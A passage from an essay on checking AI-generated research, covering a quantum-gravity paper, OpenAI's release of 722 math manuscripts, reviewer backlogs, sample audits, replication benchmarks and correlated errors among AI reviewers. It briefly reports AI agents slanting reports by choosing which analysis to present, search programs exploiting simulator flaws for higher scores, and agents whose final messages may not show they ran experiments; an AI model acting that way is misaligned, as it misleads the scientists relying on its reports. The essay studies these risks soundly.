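where s is a quarter of the horizon's area in the natural units of quantum gravity. The main term is a famous result of the 1970s. The physicist Ashoke Sen had already found the same correction, with the same 106/45, by another method. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, s is about 10⁷⁷ and the correction is about 420, so nobody will ever measure it.

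An odd fraction like 106/45 is hard to get by accident, so the agreement makes a simple slip in this part of the calculation unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence for the theory as a whole. Both methods treat gravity as small ripples on the smooth spacetime of an ordinary black hole, and Chandrasekaran cites an older result for how those ripples contribute. The fraction comes from that standard step. Summing over black holes of different sizes adds ½ to it, and converting to a fixed mass subtracts the ½. The new framework did have to supply the right geometrical factor at the edge of the black hole, but the agreement hardly tests its boldest claims, which concern strongly fluctuating spacetime, where the small-ripple approximation fails.

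The answer was also known in advance, so the calculation lacked the protection that the hidden clock gave the muon team. Nothing suggests that Chandrasekaran adjusted it to fit. But theorists can steer a calculation towards a known answer without meaning to, and an AI system can also steer towards an answer that was in its training data.

Oppenheim (2026), who works on a competing theory, objected within days in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* He proposes three quick tests for any candidate theory of quantum gravity. It should get the black hole entropy by counting the hidden arrangements, have the symmetry of Einstein's theory, and reduce to Einstein's theory when quantum effects are small. He argues that Chandrasekaran's paper fails all three, because it gets the entropy by an older mathematical shortcut, assumes the symmetry as an axiom, and bases its reduction to Einstein's theory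 on an operator that it never constructs. He also says that the paper's proof of a central claim, that a region of limited size has a finite number of independent states, assumes its conclusion.

The complaint about counting is easy to confirm. The paper infers its estimate of the number of states from the weight each state carries in the entropy calculation. Specialists need to examine the other objections, and Oppenheim partly relied on AI referees whose work he had not fully checked. For now, the theory is unproven, though it has passed one fairly narrow test.

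### Detectors that nobody would have drawn

AI systems have also designed experiments that physicists had to decode. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published gravitational-wave detector designs found by a computer search. The program tried arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other standard parts, simulated each one and kept improving those that detected waves best. In simulation, the best designs could survey up to 50 times the volume of space covered by the leading human design.

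Many of the program's designs looked like a mess. Adhikari's team took months to understand one design, which sent light round an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the sensor. They concluded that the ring probably reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried.

The physicists could see that the design scored well in the simulation without understanding the ring. But a program that searches for high scores can also find flaws in the simulator that raise them, just as a system searching for Lean proofs might find a bug in the kernel. Connecting the ring to a known principle gave the physicists a reason to expect it to work in a real detector. Engineers could also use that connection to work out which parts of the design they could safely simplify.

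### Does acceptance need understanding?

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes five stages in developing a mathematical result: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. He considers the last stage the most valuable because many applications become possible only after it. AI has sped up the early stages much more than the later ones, and Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than mathematicians can digest them, which he calls "proof indigestion". He considers a proof that nobody can explain incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

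John Jumper, of AlphaFold, takes a more relaxed view. Mihai reports that he draws a comparison with crystallographers, who may find conditions that make a protein crystallize without fully knowing why they work. Jumper sees an AI system as one more object that scientists can investigate and test. Two particle theorists in Malone's *AI's black box problem* lean the same way. David Sutherland of the University of Glasgow ranks reproducibility above interpretability, and Admir Greljo of the University of Basel says people could simply repeat an AI system's calculations and test its predictions.

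The crystallographers are a well-chosen example, because the crystal shows whether the conditions worked. If a recipe is wrong, they lose an afternoon or a few weeks, and they find out every time they use it. AlphaFold is a harder case, because a biologist may rely on a predicted protein shape without measuring it. Jumper therefore wants test data that resemble how scientists will use the system. Mihai reports that in such tests, AlphaFold predicted supposedly novel protein shapes about as accurately as others.

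Chandrasekaran's theory has no equivalent of the crystal. The only available tests are comparisons with other theory, and dozens of wrong theories could pass a few of those. Physicists therefore have to judge it by working through the argument, which they can do only if they understand it. Acceptance of a result has to depend more on explanation when fewer independent tests are possible.

Explanations also expose errors that comparing answers cannot. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of 50 unpublished problems that the physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues collected from other theorists. GPT-6 Astra's answers matched the official ones on nearly 90% of them. When Raju's team showed the model the human solutions to the rest, it pointed out subtle mistakes in them, and its true score turned out to be 49 out of 50. The conflicting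 answers showed only that somebody was wrong, and the team needed the worked solutions to find out who. Similarly, Cohen and Glashow could contradict OPERA's neutrino result only because they understood what else it implied.

Understanding why a result holds also shows where it stops holding. Physicists had repeatedly tested the rule that single-minus amplitudes vanish, but only for ordinary arrangements of gluons, where it is true. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the exception. Guevara and colleagues could find it by asking which step of the old argument for the rule fails, and the follow-up on gravitons started from the same step.

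Anne L'Huillier, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on extremely short pulses of light, gave a similar example at the Lindau meeting. In the early days of her field, atoms in intense laser light gave off unexpected bursts at much higher frequencies than the laser's. Simulations eventually reproduced the bursts, but she does not count that as understanding. The advance came when physicists made a simplified model that let them picture the pulses, which they then pursued in the laboratory.

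People can now begin to understand a result after others have already built on it, which weakens the claim that understanding must come first. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis has passed every available test, although nobody has read all of it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the company Axiom extended the proof's method to a broader family of functions within ten days, though the extension still depends on three published theorems that Lean has not checked. Meanwhile, mathematicians directed AI systems to write explanations of the proof, including one of 265 pages and another of 73 pages that lists the steps it takes on trust.

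A feeling of understanding also does not guarantee that an idea is right. At Lindau, the physicist William Phillips wore a tie patterned with atoms whose electrons circle the nucleus like planets. Physicists know that this picture is false but still use it because it helps people think. Tao makes a related point about writing, that when an AI system polishes a proof until the hard steps read as smoothly as the easy ones, readers lose the signs of where to slow down.

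Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. The gluon paper would meet this rule, and Chandrasekaran's theory very probably would too, although it may be wrong. The Riemann proof would have failed despite being correct, because Alpöge had not mastered large parts of it when he released it. The rule is therefore a poor test of whether a result is true, and is better suited to deciding which results deserve journal space and referees' time. Applied to all publication, it would have kept the Riemann proof from the people who are now explaining it.

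## Expert review when results arrive by the hundred

Most scientific claims never get a special experiment or a machine-checked proof. Specialists read them, and a claim survives if nobody finds a serious mistake. This works only if some people can follow the argument and are willing to take the time to do so.

Expert reviewers were easy to find when Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Six referees shared the 200-page manuscript, where a journal would normally use two or three. One of them, Nick Katz of Princeton, spent much of the summer on a single chapter and emailed Wiles whenever he could not follow a step. Wiles answered most of the questions quickly. In late August Katz asked one that Wiles could not answer, and part of the argument turned out not to work. Wiles needed more than a year and the help of his former student Richard Taylor to get round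 the problem.

Journals rarely pay referees. People review papers partly to see new results early and partly because others do the same for them. Achim cites a 2007 survey in which reviewers named a manuscript's likely contribution to their field as one of their main reasons for agreeing to review it.

Experts can also examine a result in public, without a journal. In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, circulated a claimed proof that P ≠ NP, which would have settled the best-known open problem in computer science. Mathematicians and computer scientists discussed it on a blog and a shared web page, and within about a week they found flaws that nobody has repaired.

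Wiles and Deolalikar each asked experts to read one manuscript on a famous problem and could explain what he meant. In October 2026, OpenAI gave mathematicians 722 manuscripts at once, with no named author to ask.

### The release of 6 October

The manuscripts appeared on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they covered 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, or about two manuscripts per problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

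*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed the release four days later. OpenAI said that the model had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses to the release. News of it spread by private message before most people had read the announcement. Xiaolei Wu woke up to many messages with the same PDF attached, and saw that it listed almost every major open problem in his field, group theory. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, which the model had used on two seemingly unrelated problems. Mathematicians like Sauer can probably check such proofs fastest, because they already know where the method tends to fail.

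On 7 October, less than 24 hours after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and invalidated a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 more, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

Results with a short Lean statement were the easiest to confirm. A 199-page manuscript proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement was nine lines long and used Mathlib's existing definition of zeta, and an outsider repeated the Lean check within days. But as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in general matched the problems they were supposed to settle, and some, such as the one for Lech's conjecture, did not.

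The manuscripts without Lean proofs needed human readers. OpenAI warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) records. That page, on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, sorts 103 of the 372 groups of results by topic so that specialists can find the ones they are able to judge without searching through hundreds of unfamiliar papers.

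Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the problems, had not yet read any of the proofs in detail when he sent in his reaction. From a glance, he thought the write-ups "vary wildly in quality", and he expected the checking to take months. The early withdrawals show that public scrutiny can find an error in a day, but we can infer little from them about manuscripts that nobody had opened.

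### What the advisory group asked for

Before the release, OpenAI had announced that it had many results, without giving details, and nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed a protest called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. OpenAI then approached several prominent mathematicians about forming an advisory board, who instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine unpaid members include the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten.

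Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, concedes that companies can ignore the group and will probably try to use its advice for publicity. He joined mainly because he thinks mathematicians who refuse to say how a company should publish its results are in a poor position to complain about how it does so. A commenter, Jerome Buzzi, replied that the companies could easily have hired mathematicians to teach them academic standards if they had been interested.

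AGMAI received more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians and published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. The advice starts from the norm that authors understand their argument, have checked it themselves and take responsibility for it. If at least one mathematician fully understands an AI-generated result, that person should publish it in the usual way, with a preprint, a journal submission and talks. Most of the advice concerns results that nobody understands yet.

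OpenAI published a week later and wrote in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on this advice. It followed some of it:

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| A scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations. It said it was still exploring alternatives |
| Thorough citations and readable papers | Uneven write-ups, with a promise to do better in future releases |
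| The model's name, prompts, reasoning summary, time and cost for every result | An unnamed internal model, prompts and summaries for ten results, and estimates of computing |
| Formal proofs where possible | Complete Lean proofs for about 42% of the problems, with more to follow |
| How the company chose the problems, and how many similar ones the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 attempts |
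| Money for human understanding, distributed by existing nonprofit bodies | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |
| No testing of advanced problems on private models | Testing continues |

The group's last request was the most radical: "we ask them to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". It presented the rest of its advice as a second-best for companies that continue such tests. OpenAI replied in effect that it needs the tests to build better tools for scientists, and said it was working towards releasing the model.

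OpenAI mostly followed the advice that was easy to follow. For a reviewer, the uneven write-ups are a bigger problem than the missing prompts, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how somebody obtained it. AGMAI had asked companies to have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper and search the literature for related ideas, so that mathematicians would not have to do it afterwards. If the company doesn't do this, every reader has to do it separately.

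The group advised releasing the results as soon as possible, but in a form that takes time to prepare. A week is not long to tidy up 722 manuscripts, even with AI help. A slower release would have been easier to read, but mathematicians would meanwhile have kept working on problems that OpenAI had already solved.

Some objected to the release itself. Wilton compared it to a tsunami and argued that open problems are a resource, built up over decades, that gives mathematicians long-term goals and a measure of progress. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes a statement in which the Association for Human Mathematics complained, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Many people mocked that sentence online, and Aaronson, a computer scientist, asks whether Hardy should have said the same to Ramanujan. The complaint is weak as a view about which theorems should be proved,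 but it has some force as an objection about labour, because the company decided when to publish and mathematicians have to do the reading.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

Suppose an expert needs 20 hours to check one manuscript, though the longer ones would take more. The 722 manuscripts then need 14,440 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person. Few experts can review full-time. If each volunteer worked four hours a week, 72 of them would need about a year. Their specialties would also have to match the manuscripts, because a group theorist cannot usually check a proof in number theory.

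Lean reduces the total less than one might hope. Suppose 42% of the manuscripts have complete Lean proofs, and an expert needs only two hours per proof to check that it proves the right statement. The total falls to about 9,000 hours, nearly all spent on the manuscripts without Lean proofs.

The computing cost much less than expert reading would. OpenAI says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. At those prices, the 372 successes cost between about $37,000 and $372,000. If experts charged $100 an hour, the reading would cost $1.4 million.

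If no new manuscripts arrived, the readers, checking 60 a month, would finish the October release in about a year. If another 100 arrived every month, the queue would grow by 40 a month, and after a year 1,202 manuscripts would be waiting. A new manuscript would then wait 20 months, and the wait would keep growing without limit. Even if only 50 arrived each month, the readers would take six years to clear the original pile, because they would have time for only ten old manuscripts a month.

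Hiring more reviewers or speeding up their checks helps only if results are then checked faster than they arrive. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* makes the more general point that the number of papers multiplied by the effort needed to check each has to stay within what the community can supply. Better AI models can easily increase the number of papers, since one improved system can produce many more, but someone still has to check each one.

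Plenty of published papers have never had a careful reader, and a long queue of unchecked theorems does little harm as long as everybody treats them as unchecked. The danger begins when other results depend on an unchecked theorem. One OpenAI manuscript deals with Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and as of 10 October nobody had confirmed either. If each of the three manuscripts had an independent 5% chance of a fatal mistake, the conclusion would have about a 14% chance of depending on at least one such mistake.

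Readers should therefore start with the manuscripts that others rely on. Four other papers in the release, for example, rely on the paper about the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Among the three withdrawn papers, a reader who began with the two dependent ones could have worked through both without finding the sign error in the paper they relied on.

### Keeping reviewers willing

These calculations treat the number of willing reviewers as fixed. In Achim's economic model that number can fall, because AI makes it easier for weak researchers to imitate strong ones, and reviewers volunteer less time when they expect reviewing to achieve less.

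The journal editor in the model can see only a project's scope, or ambition. To keep out weak work that imitates strong work, the editor has to demand broader and broader papers, which take longer to review. Eventually no finite amount of reviewing time is enough, and the editor has to start treating strong and weak work alike. Even before that, the editor gives strong work less scrutiny than it deserves and weak work more, to make imitation less attractive.

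Achim also cites some evidence that polished writing is becoming a less useful sign of quality. More sophisticated writing is associated with a lower chance of publication among manuscripts written with AI help, but a higher chance among human-written ones. According to the same study, researchers who adopted language models produced between 24% and 89% more manuscripts, depending on their field and circumstances. These findings are consistent with the model's mechanism, but they don't show that reviewers are withdrawing because of it.

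In the model, faster checking and better initial screening both increase the amount of verified knowledge, and a submission fee that depends on a paper's scope can discourage imitation. In a version with two kinds of researcher, such a fee can eliminate the problem once papers are easy enough to produce. However, a fee would hardly deter a large AI company, and it could keep out a talented mathematician with no grant.

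STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has limited each author to five submissions for 2027. The programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The experimental rules also make all submissions public, with authors' names, and require each to include a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

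The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions. In November 2026, the public list for 2027 had 1,665. If each submission needs three reviews, the committee needs about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400. The limit of five did not prevent this doubling, though there might have been even more submissions without it. Publishing the names probably deters some careless work, because a bad paper stays attached to its author even after a rejection. The video takes some effort to fake and quickly gives reviewers an idea of whether anybody understands the argument. It can't show whether the argument is correct, because people can give a clear talk about a false proof.

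Other proposals would reward the people who do the checking. Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in late October, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities give credit for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. It also recommends putting less weight on who proved a result first when an AI tool could have produced the argument with little work. It says that authors remain responsible for their claims even when a computer has checked them.

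Giving reviewers formal credit seems a sensible response to the volunteer problem, because a young mathematician who spends three months on somebody else's proof has little to show a hiring committee. The credit would also have to cover proofs that fail, since a reviewer who finds a fatal error after a month of reading has helped the community but has no readable proof to publish.

Authors could also make papers easier to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures* proposes "blueprints", diagrams that link a research project's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions to show what supports or contradicts what. A reader could then examine one link without reconstructing the whole argument from prose. Mathematicians already use a similar tool to divide up large Lean projects. Drawing up a blueprint takes expert judgement, but the author only has to do it once to help every later reader. An AI system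 could also produce one, though a reader would have to check that it had not left out an awkward assumption.

### Checking a sample

When nobody can read everything, people can still learn how reliable a collection is by checking a random part of it. If 5% of the results are wrong, a random one is sound with probability 0.95. The chance that n independent checks find at least one error is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

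With 59 checks, this comes to just over 95%. At 20 hours each, those checks would take one expert about seven months, compared with seven years for all 722 manuscripts. A team of specialists could finish the 59 checks in a few weeks.

If the 59 checks find no errors, an error rate of 5% or more becomes hard to believe. But 5% of 722 is 36 manuscripts, so a few dozen could still contain errors, and the sample wouldn't show which ones. Ruling out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 checks, or somewhat fewer in a collection of this size. Sampling is therefore a good way to expose a careless producer, but a poor way to certify that a producer is careful. Anyone who wants to build on a particular theorem still needs to check it.

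The calculation also assumes that checkers catch every error in the manuscripts they review. If they miss half, 59 checks have only a 78% chance of exposing the problem, and 119 are needed to restore the chance to 95%. An auditor can estimate the miss rate by slipping a few manuscripts with known mistakes into the sample, much as LIGO's managers planted a false signal.

The sample has to be random, and someone other than the producer should draw it after the producer has finalized the files. The corrections to OpenAI's release can't replace such a sample, because readers went first to the problems they cared about and left many others unread. Three manuscripts were withdrawn and 14 repaired in four days, which is 2.4% of the total, but the true rate of mistakes may be several times higher. The rate also depends on what counts as a mistake, since withdrawals alone make up only 0.4%. The auditors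 should settle on a definition before they start, or they will be tempted to decide case by case.

Kosmos, a research system that the company Edison Scientific introduced in 2025, offers an early example of such an audit. Kosmos reads papers and analyses data for hours, then writes a report. Mitchener and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had outside scientists grade 102 statements from three of these reports, and they judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The result varied with the kind of statement:

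| Kind of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combined the two | 57.9% |

The overall figure therefore depended heavily on the mix of statement types. Judging by the percentages, only 19 of the 102 statements were interpretations, and the graders accepted 11 of them. With so few, the true rate for interpretations could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. Three reports are also a small sample, since statements in the same report can share a mistake.

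Kosmos is now an old system, and its scores are a poor guide to current ones. The pattern in those scores is more useful. The least reliable statements were the interpretations, which would matter most to a reader, since scientists rarely read a report just to learn that a correlation was 0.4. An audit that samples all statements equally will mostly check routine ones, so auditors would do better to draw a separate sample of interpretations, large enough to give a firm answer. For an interpretation error rate of 5%, that again means 59 interpretations, about three times as many as the Kosmos graders had.

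## AI systems as reviewers and replicators

Human reviewers cannot keep up with results that arrive by the hundred. An AI model can read a long manuscript in minutes, and its operator can run many copies at once, so the obvious proposal is to have AI systems check the work of other AI systems.

Reviewers look for errors in the argument, sometimes rerun the code and analysis, and judge whether the claim matters. A person can confirm a reported error by looking at the line in question, and can compare the output of a rerun with the published number. Importance has no known correct answer to compare against, so a poor judgement of it is hard to catch.

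### Finding errors in an argument

Readers using AI models found problems in Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis within about eight hours. A mathematician reading ten pages an hour, which is fast for a new proof, would have needed 94 hours to read it. Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, had already studied the draft for months, and Ravi Vakil's *Hurried Announcement* (2026) described it as "so far looking good".

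The mathematician John Baez summarized the problems in the draft, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026). One key calculation appeared to be wrong and one inference did not follow. The part that should have derived the final conclusion contained only placeholder text, and the central theorem was missing. A human reader could notice the missing theorem without AI, but the problems with the calculation and the inference could have taken weeks to reach. Masullo said he knew the draft contained many errors and was not fit to circulate, and that he had planned to spend about another year revising it. Conrad says a major revision is under way.

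A list of errors in a proof does not show whether they can be fixed. Wiles found a way around a serious gap in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) mentions receiving several AI analyses that pointed to "serious" errors in Masullo's draft. Persiflage already doubted the proof but did not take the analyses at face value, because ChatGPT often objects strongly to errors that are easy to fix.

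Early in 2026, Google researchers reported having the company's Gemini model review a cryptography paper, check its own review for mistakes and then revise it. The model found that a definition in the paper required a property to hold exactly, while the construction achieved it only approximately. Human experts confirmed the flaw. GPT-6 Astra also found subtle mistakes in the human solutions to Suvrat Raju's physics problems.

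These cases show that AI models can find real errors, but not how many they miss. People publish the errors a model found, but they can count the ones it missed only if they know about them from another source. In 2023 Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah solved this problem by writing 13 short computer science papers, each with one deliberate error. GPT-4 found seven of the errors. Their method is more important than the score because GPT-4 is long out of date.

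Human reviewers are a weak standard for judging AI reviewers. In a trial published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied spotted an average of about two.

Some flaws cannot be detected from the finished paper alone. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, both AI and human reviewers passed most of the slanted reports because the bias lay in which analysis each agent chose to report. Reviewers might have caught the bias if they had seen the agent's full log, but reading faster would not have helped.

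### Rerunning published work

PaperBench (2025) is the best-known early test of AI replication. It asked agents to rebuild the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code. Graders marked each attempt against a detailed checklist written with the original authors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives the best agent's score as 21%. On a smaller set of papers that human experts also attempted, the agent scored 27% and the experts 41%.

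Two tests from autumn 2026 use newer agents and count complete reproductions. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference, with one number fixed in advance that an agent had to recover from each. It groups the papers by what their authors had released. *PAPERBENCHX* (UniPat AI, 2026) covers 93 papers in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. Its agents had to run specialist simulation software as well as write code, typically within about seven hours.

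| Test | What the agent received | Papers fully reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| RECLAIM | Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| RECLAIM | Code and data | 27% |
| RECLAIM | Data but no code | 15% |
| PaperBenchX | Paper, task description and simulation software | 14% |

RECLAIM did not include the strongest closed models, so its scores probably understate what AI can do. PaperBenchX, which did include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, tested ten combinations of model and software. None fully reproduced more than 13 papers, and all ten failed on 71 papers. With partial credit, average scores ranged from 28% to 59%, because agents often built and ran a simulation but failed to show that its output supported the paper's claim.

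The agents often failed through carelessness. In 63 of RECLAIM's 400 runs, the agent wrote the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) offers a plausible explanation: developers train agents mostly on well-specified problems, while a replicator has to work out what a paper leaves out.

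Reproducing a result is much easier when working code exists. Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an older test that asks agents to rerun released code already known to work. Agents could also score well by remembering the published answer. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested for this by giving agents anonymized code and data and asking which paper they came from. The agents rarely identified the paper, and they gave the correct publication year, the easiest detail to guess, at most 48.1% of the time.

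AI research systems do not always leave enough behind for others to rerun their work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records of steps needed to repeat a particular run.

A failed replication by an AI agent with a low success rate is weak evidence against a paper. Suppose 80% of a journal's papers are reproducible, and an agent reproduces 41% of those and none of the others. A failed attempt lowers the chance that a paper is reproducible only from 80% to 70%. If the agent reproduces only 14% of the reproducible papers, the chance falls to 77%. The organizers of a 2026 replication challenge at a machine-learning conference sensibly checked for themselves every claim by an agent that a paper's result was false.

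A successful replication is much stronger evidence, provided the agent really ran the experiment. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) warns that an agent's final message is not enough to show this. In PaperBenchX, the graders therefore delete the agent's outputs, rerun its code without internet access and mark only what the rerun produces. RECLAIM uses another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, to trace every reported number to the run that produced it, and a number copied from the paper scores zero. Three people graded the same runs without seeing the model's marks, and their verdicts matched the model's fairly well. This is a good use of an AI checker because a person can open the files that contain the evidence.

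### Judging whether a claim matters

AI systems do worse when they give a paper an overall mark. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, built a system that writes machine-learning papers and an automated reviewer that grades them. The reviewer produces five reviews and combines them into a decision. On papers submitted to a leading conference in 2025, it predicted the conference's decisions with a balanced accuracy of 66% (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so guessing scores 50%). Human reviewers also scored 66% in an earlier experiment at a similar conference.

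The equal scores hide opposite faults:

| | Accepted papers it would reject | Rejected papers it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 52% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer | 17% | 52% |

Suppose a conference has accepted 300 of 1,000 submissions. At these rates, a second set of human reviewers would accept 263, including 119 the conference had rejected. The automated reviewer would accept 613, including 364 the conference had rejected. A reviewer this lenient is the wrong kind to add when weak papers are arriving faster than anyone can read them, though newer models may be stricter and the conference's own decisions are not always right.

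Other studies have found similar results. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one in which AI reviewers gave AI-written papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave the same papers 3.8. In another, the share of AI-written papers judged comparable to human work ranged from 14% to 82%, depending on which model judged them. In a third, an automated review accepted 10 of 45 AI-written manuscripts, but 59% of the human reviews of those 10 reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

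You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, argue that predicting human scores is the wrong goal even for an accurate model. A human score is often a quick impression, and copying it adds no checking. In their simple model, the correlation between a paper's score and its true value is

correlation = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

Here q is the share of papers that somebody checks, and r is the ratio of the error in quick impressions to the real differences between papers. If reviewers check a quarter of the papers and r is 1, the correlation is 0.8. If polished AI writing makes impressions less reliable and raises r to 4, the correlation falls to 0.55. A tool that imitates reviewers leaves q at a quarter, while one that does some of the checking and raises q to three-quarters increases the correlation to 0.89. The formula optimistically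 assumes that a check always reveals a paper's true value, but the argument for using AI to check claims rather than score them does not depend on the exact numbers.

### How often models make the same mistake

Using several AI checkers to compensate for the unreliability of one works well only if they miss different things, and there is a good deal of evidence that they miss the same things.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that AI models from different companies tend to propose similar hypotheses, a result they call the "hypothesis hivemind" in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They gave 102 papers in materials science and biology to 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. Software then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers.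 For the materials papers, answers from different companies' models averaged 0.64, only slightly below the 0.72 for repeated answers from a single model. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6.

Bisht and colleagues suspect that models propose similar ideas because a stage of training rewards answers people find familiar, though the experiment did not test this. Some of the overlap is harmless, since scientists who read the same paper would also suggest some of the same next steps. Models that propose similar ideas may also still overlook different errors.

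Tests with known answers measure shared errors directly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

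Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more similar errors. It also found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent reviews.

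None of these tests involved reviewing papers. A multiple-choice question may contain one especially tempting wrong answer, which would raise the agreement, so the figures cannot be applied directly to peer review. They are still a reason not to assume that AI reviewers are independent of one another.

### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose each checker misses a particular kind of flaw 10% of the time. Two independent checkers both miss it in 10% of 10% of cases, or 1%. Now suppose that in 60% of cases the second checker simply repeats the first one's verdict, and that it works independently in the other 40%. The chance that both miss the flaw is

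0.10 × (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10) = 0.064

or 6.4%. The second checker was supposed to reduce the misses by nine-tenths and has reduced them by about a third.

More checkers hardly help if they all repeat the first verdict in the same 60% of cases:

| Number of checkers | All miss the flaw, if independent | All miss the flaw, with 60% repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.04% |
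| 4 | 0.01% | 6.004% |

If the checkers repeat each other's mistakes, the share of flawed manuscripts that get through never falls below 6%, however many checkers the operator adds. Among 1,000 flawed manuscripts, four independent checkers would probably catch every flaw, while four that repeat each other's mistakes would let about 60 through. All four would agree that those 60 were sound, and anyone who treated their agreement as independent evidence would be far too confident.

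A weak second checker that fails for different reasons from the first can be more useful than a strong one that fails for the same reasons. Suppose the first checker misses 10% of flaws, and the second is a crude numerical test that misses half of them, independently of the first. Both then miss a flaw in 5% of cases, compared with 6.4% when the second checker is another excellent AI model. Running the first model again is usually the worst choice because it tends to repeat its own errors, just as OPERA's rerun could not reveal the loose fibre that affected both runs.

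### Getting more out of AI checkers

Using models from different developers is the easiest remedy, but probably a modest one. If it reduces repetition from 60% to 40%, two checkers both miss a flaw in 4.6% of cases, and the lowest rate achievable by adding more checkers falls to 4%. That improvement is worth the price of a second subscription, but somebody should measure it for the specific models used.

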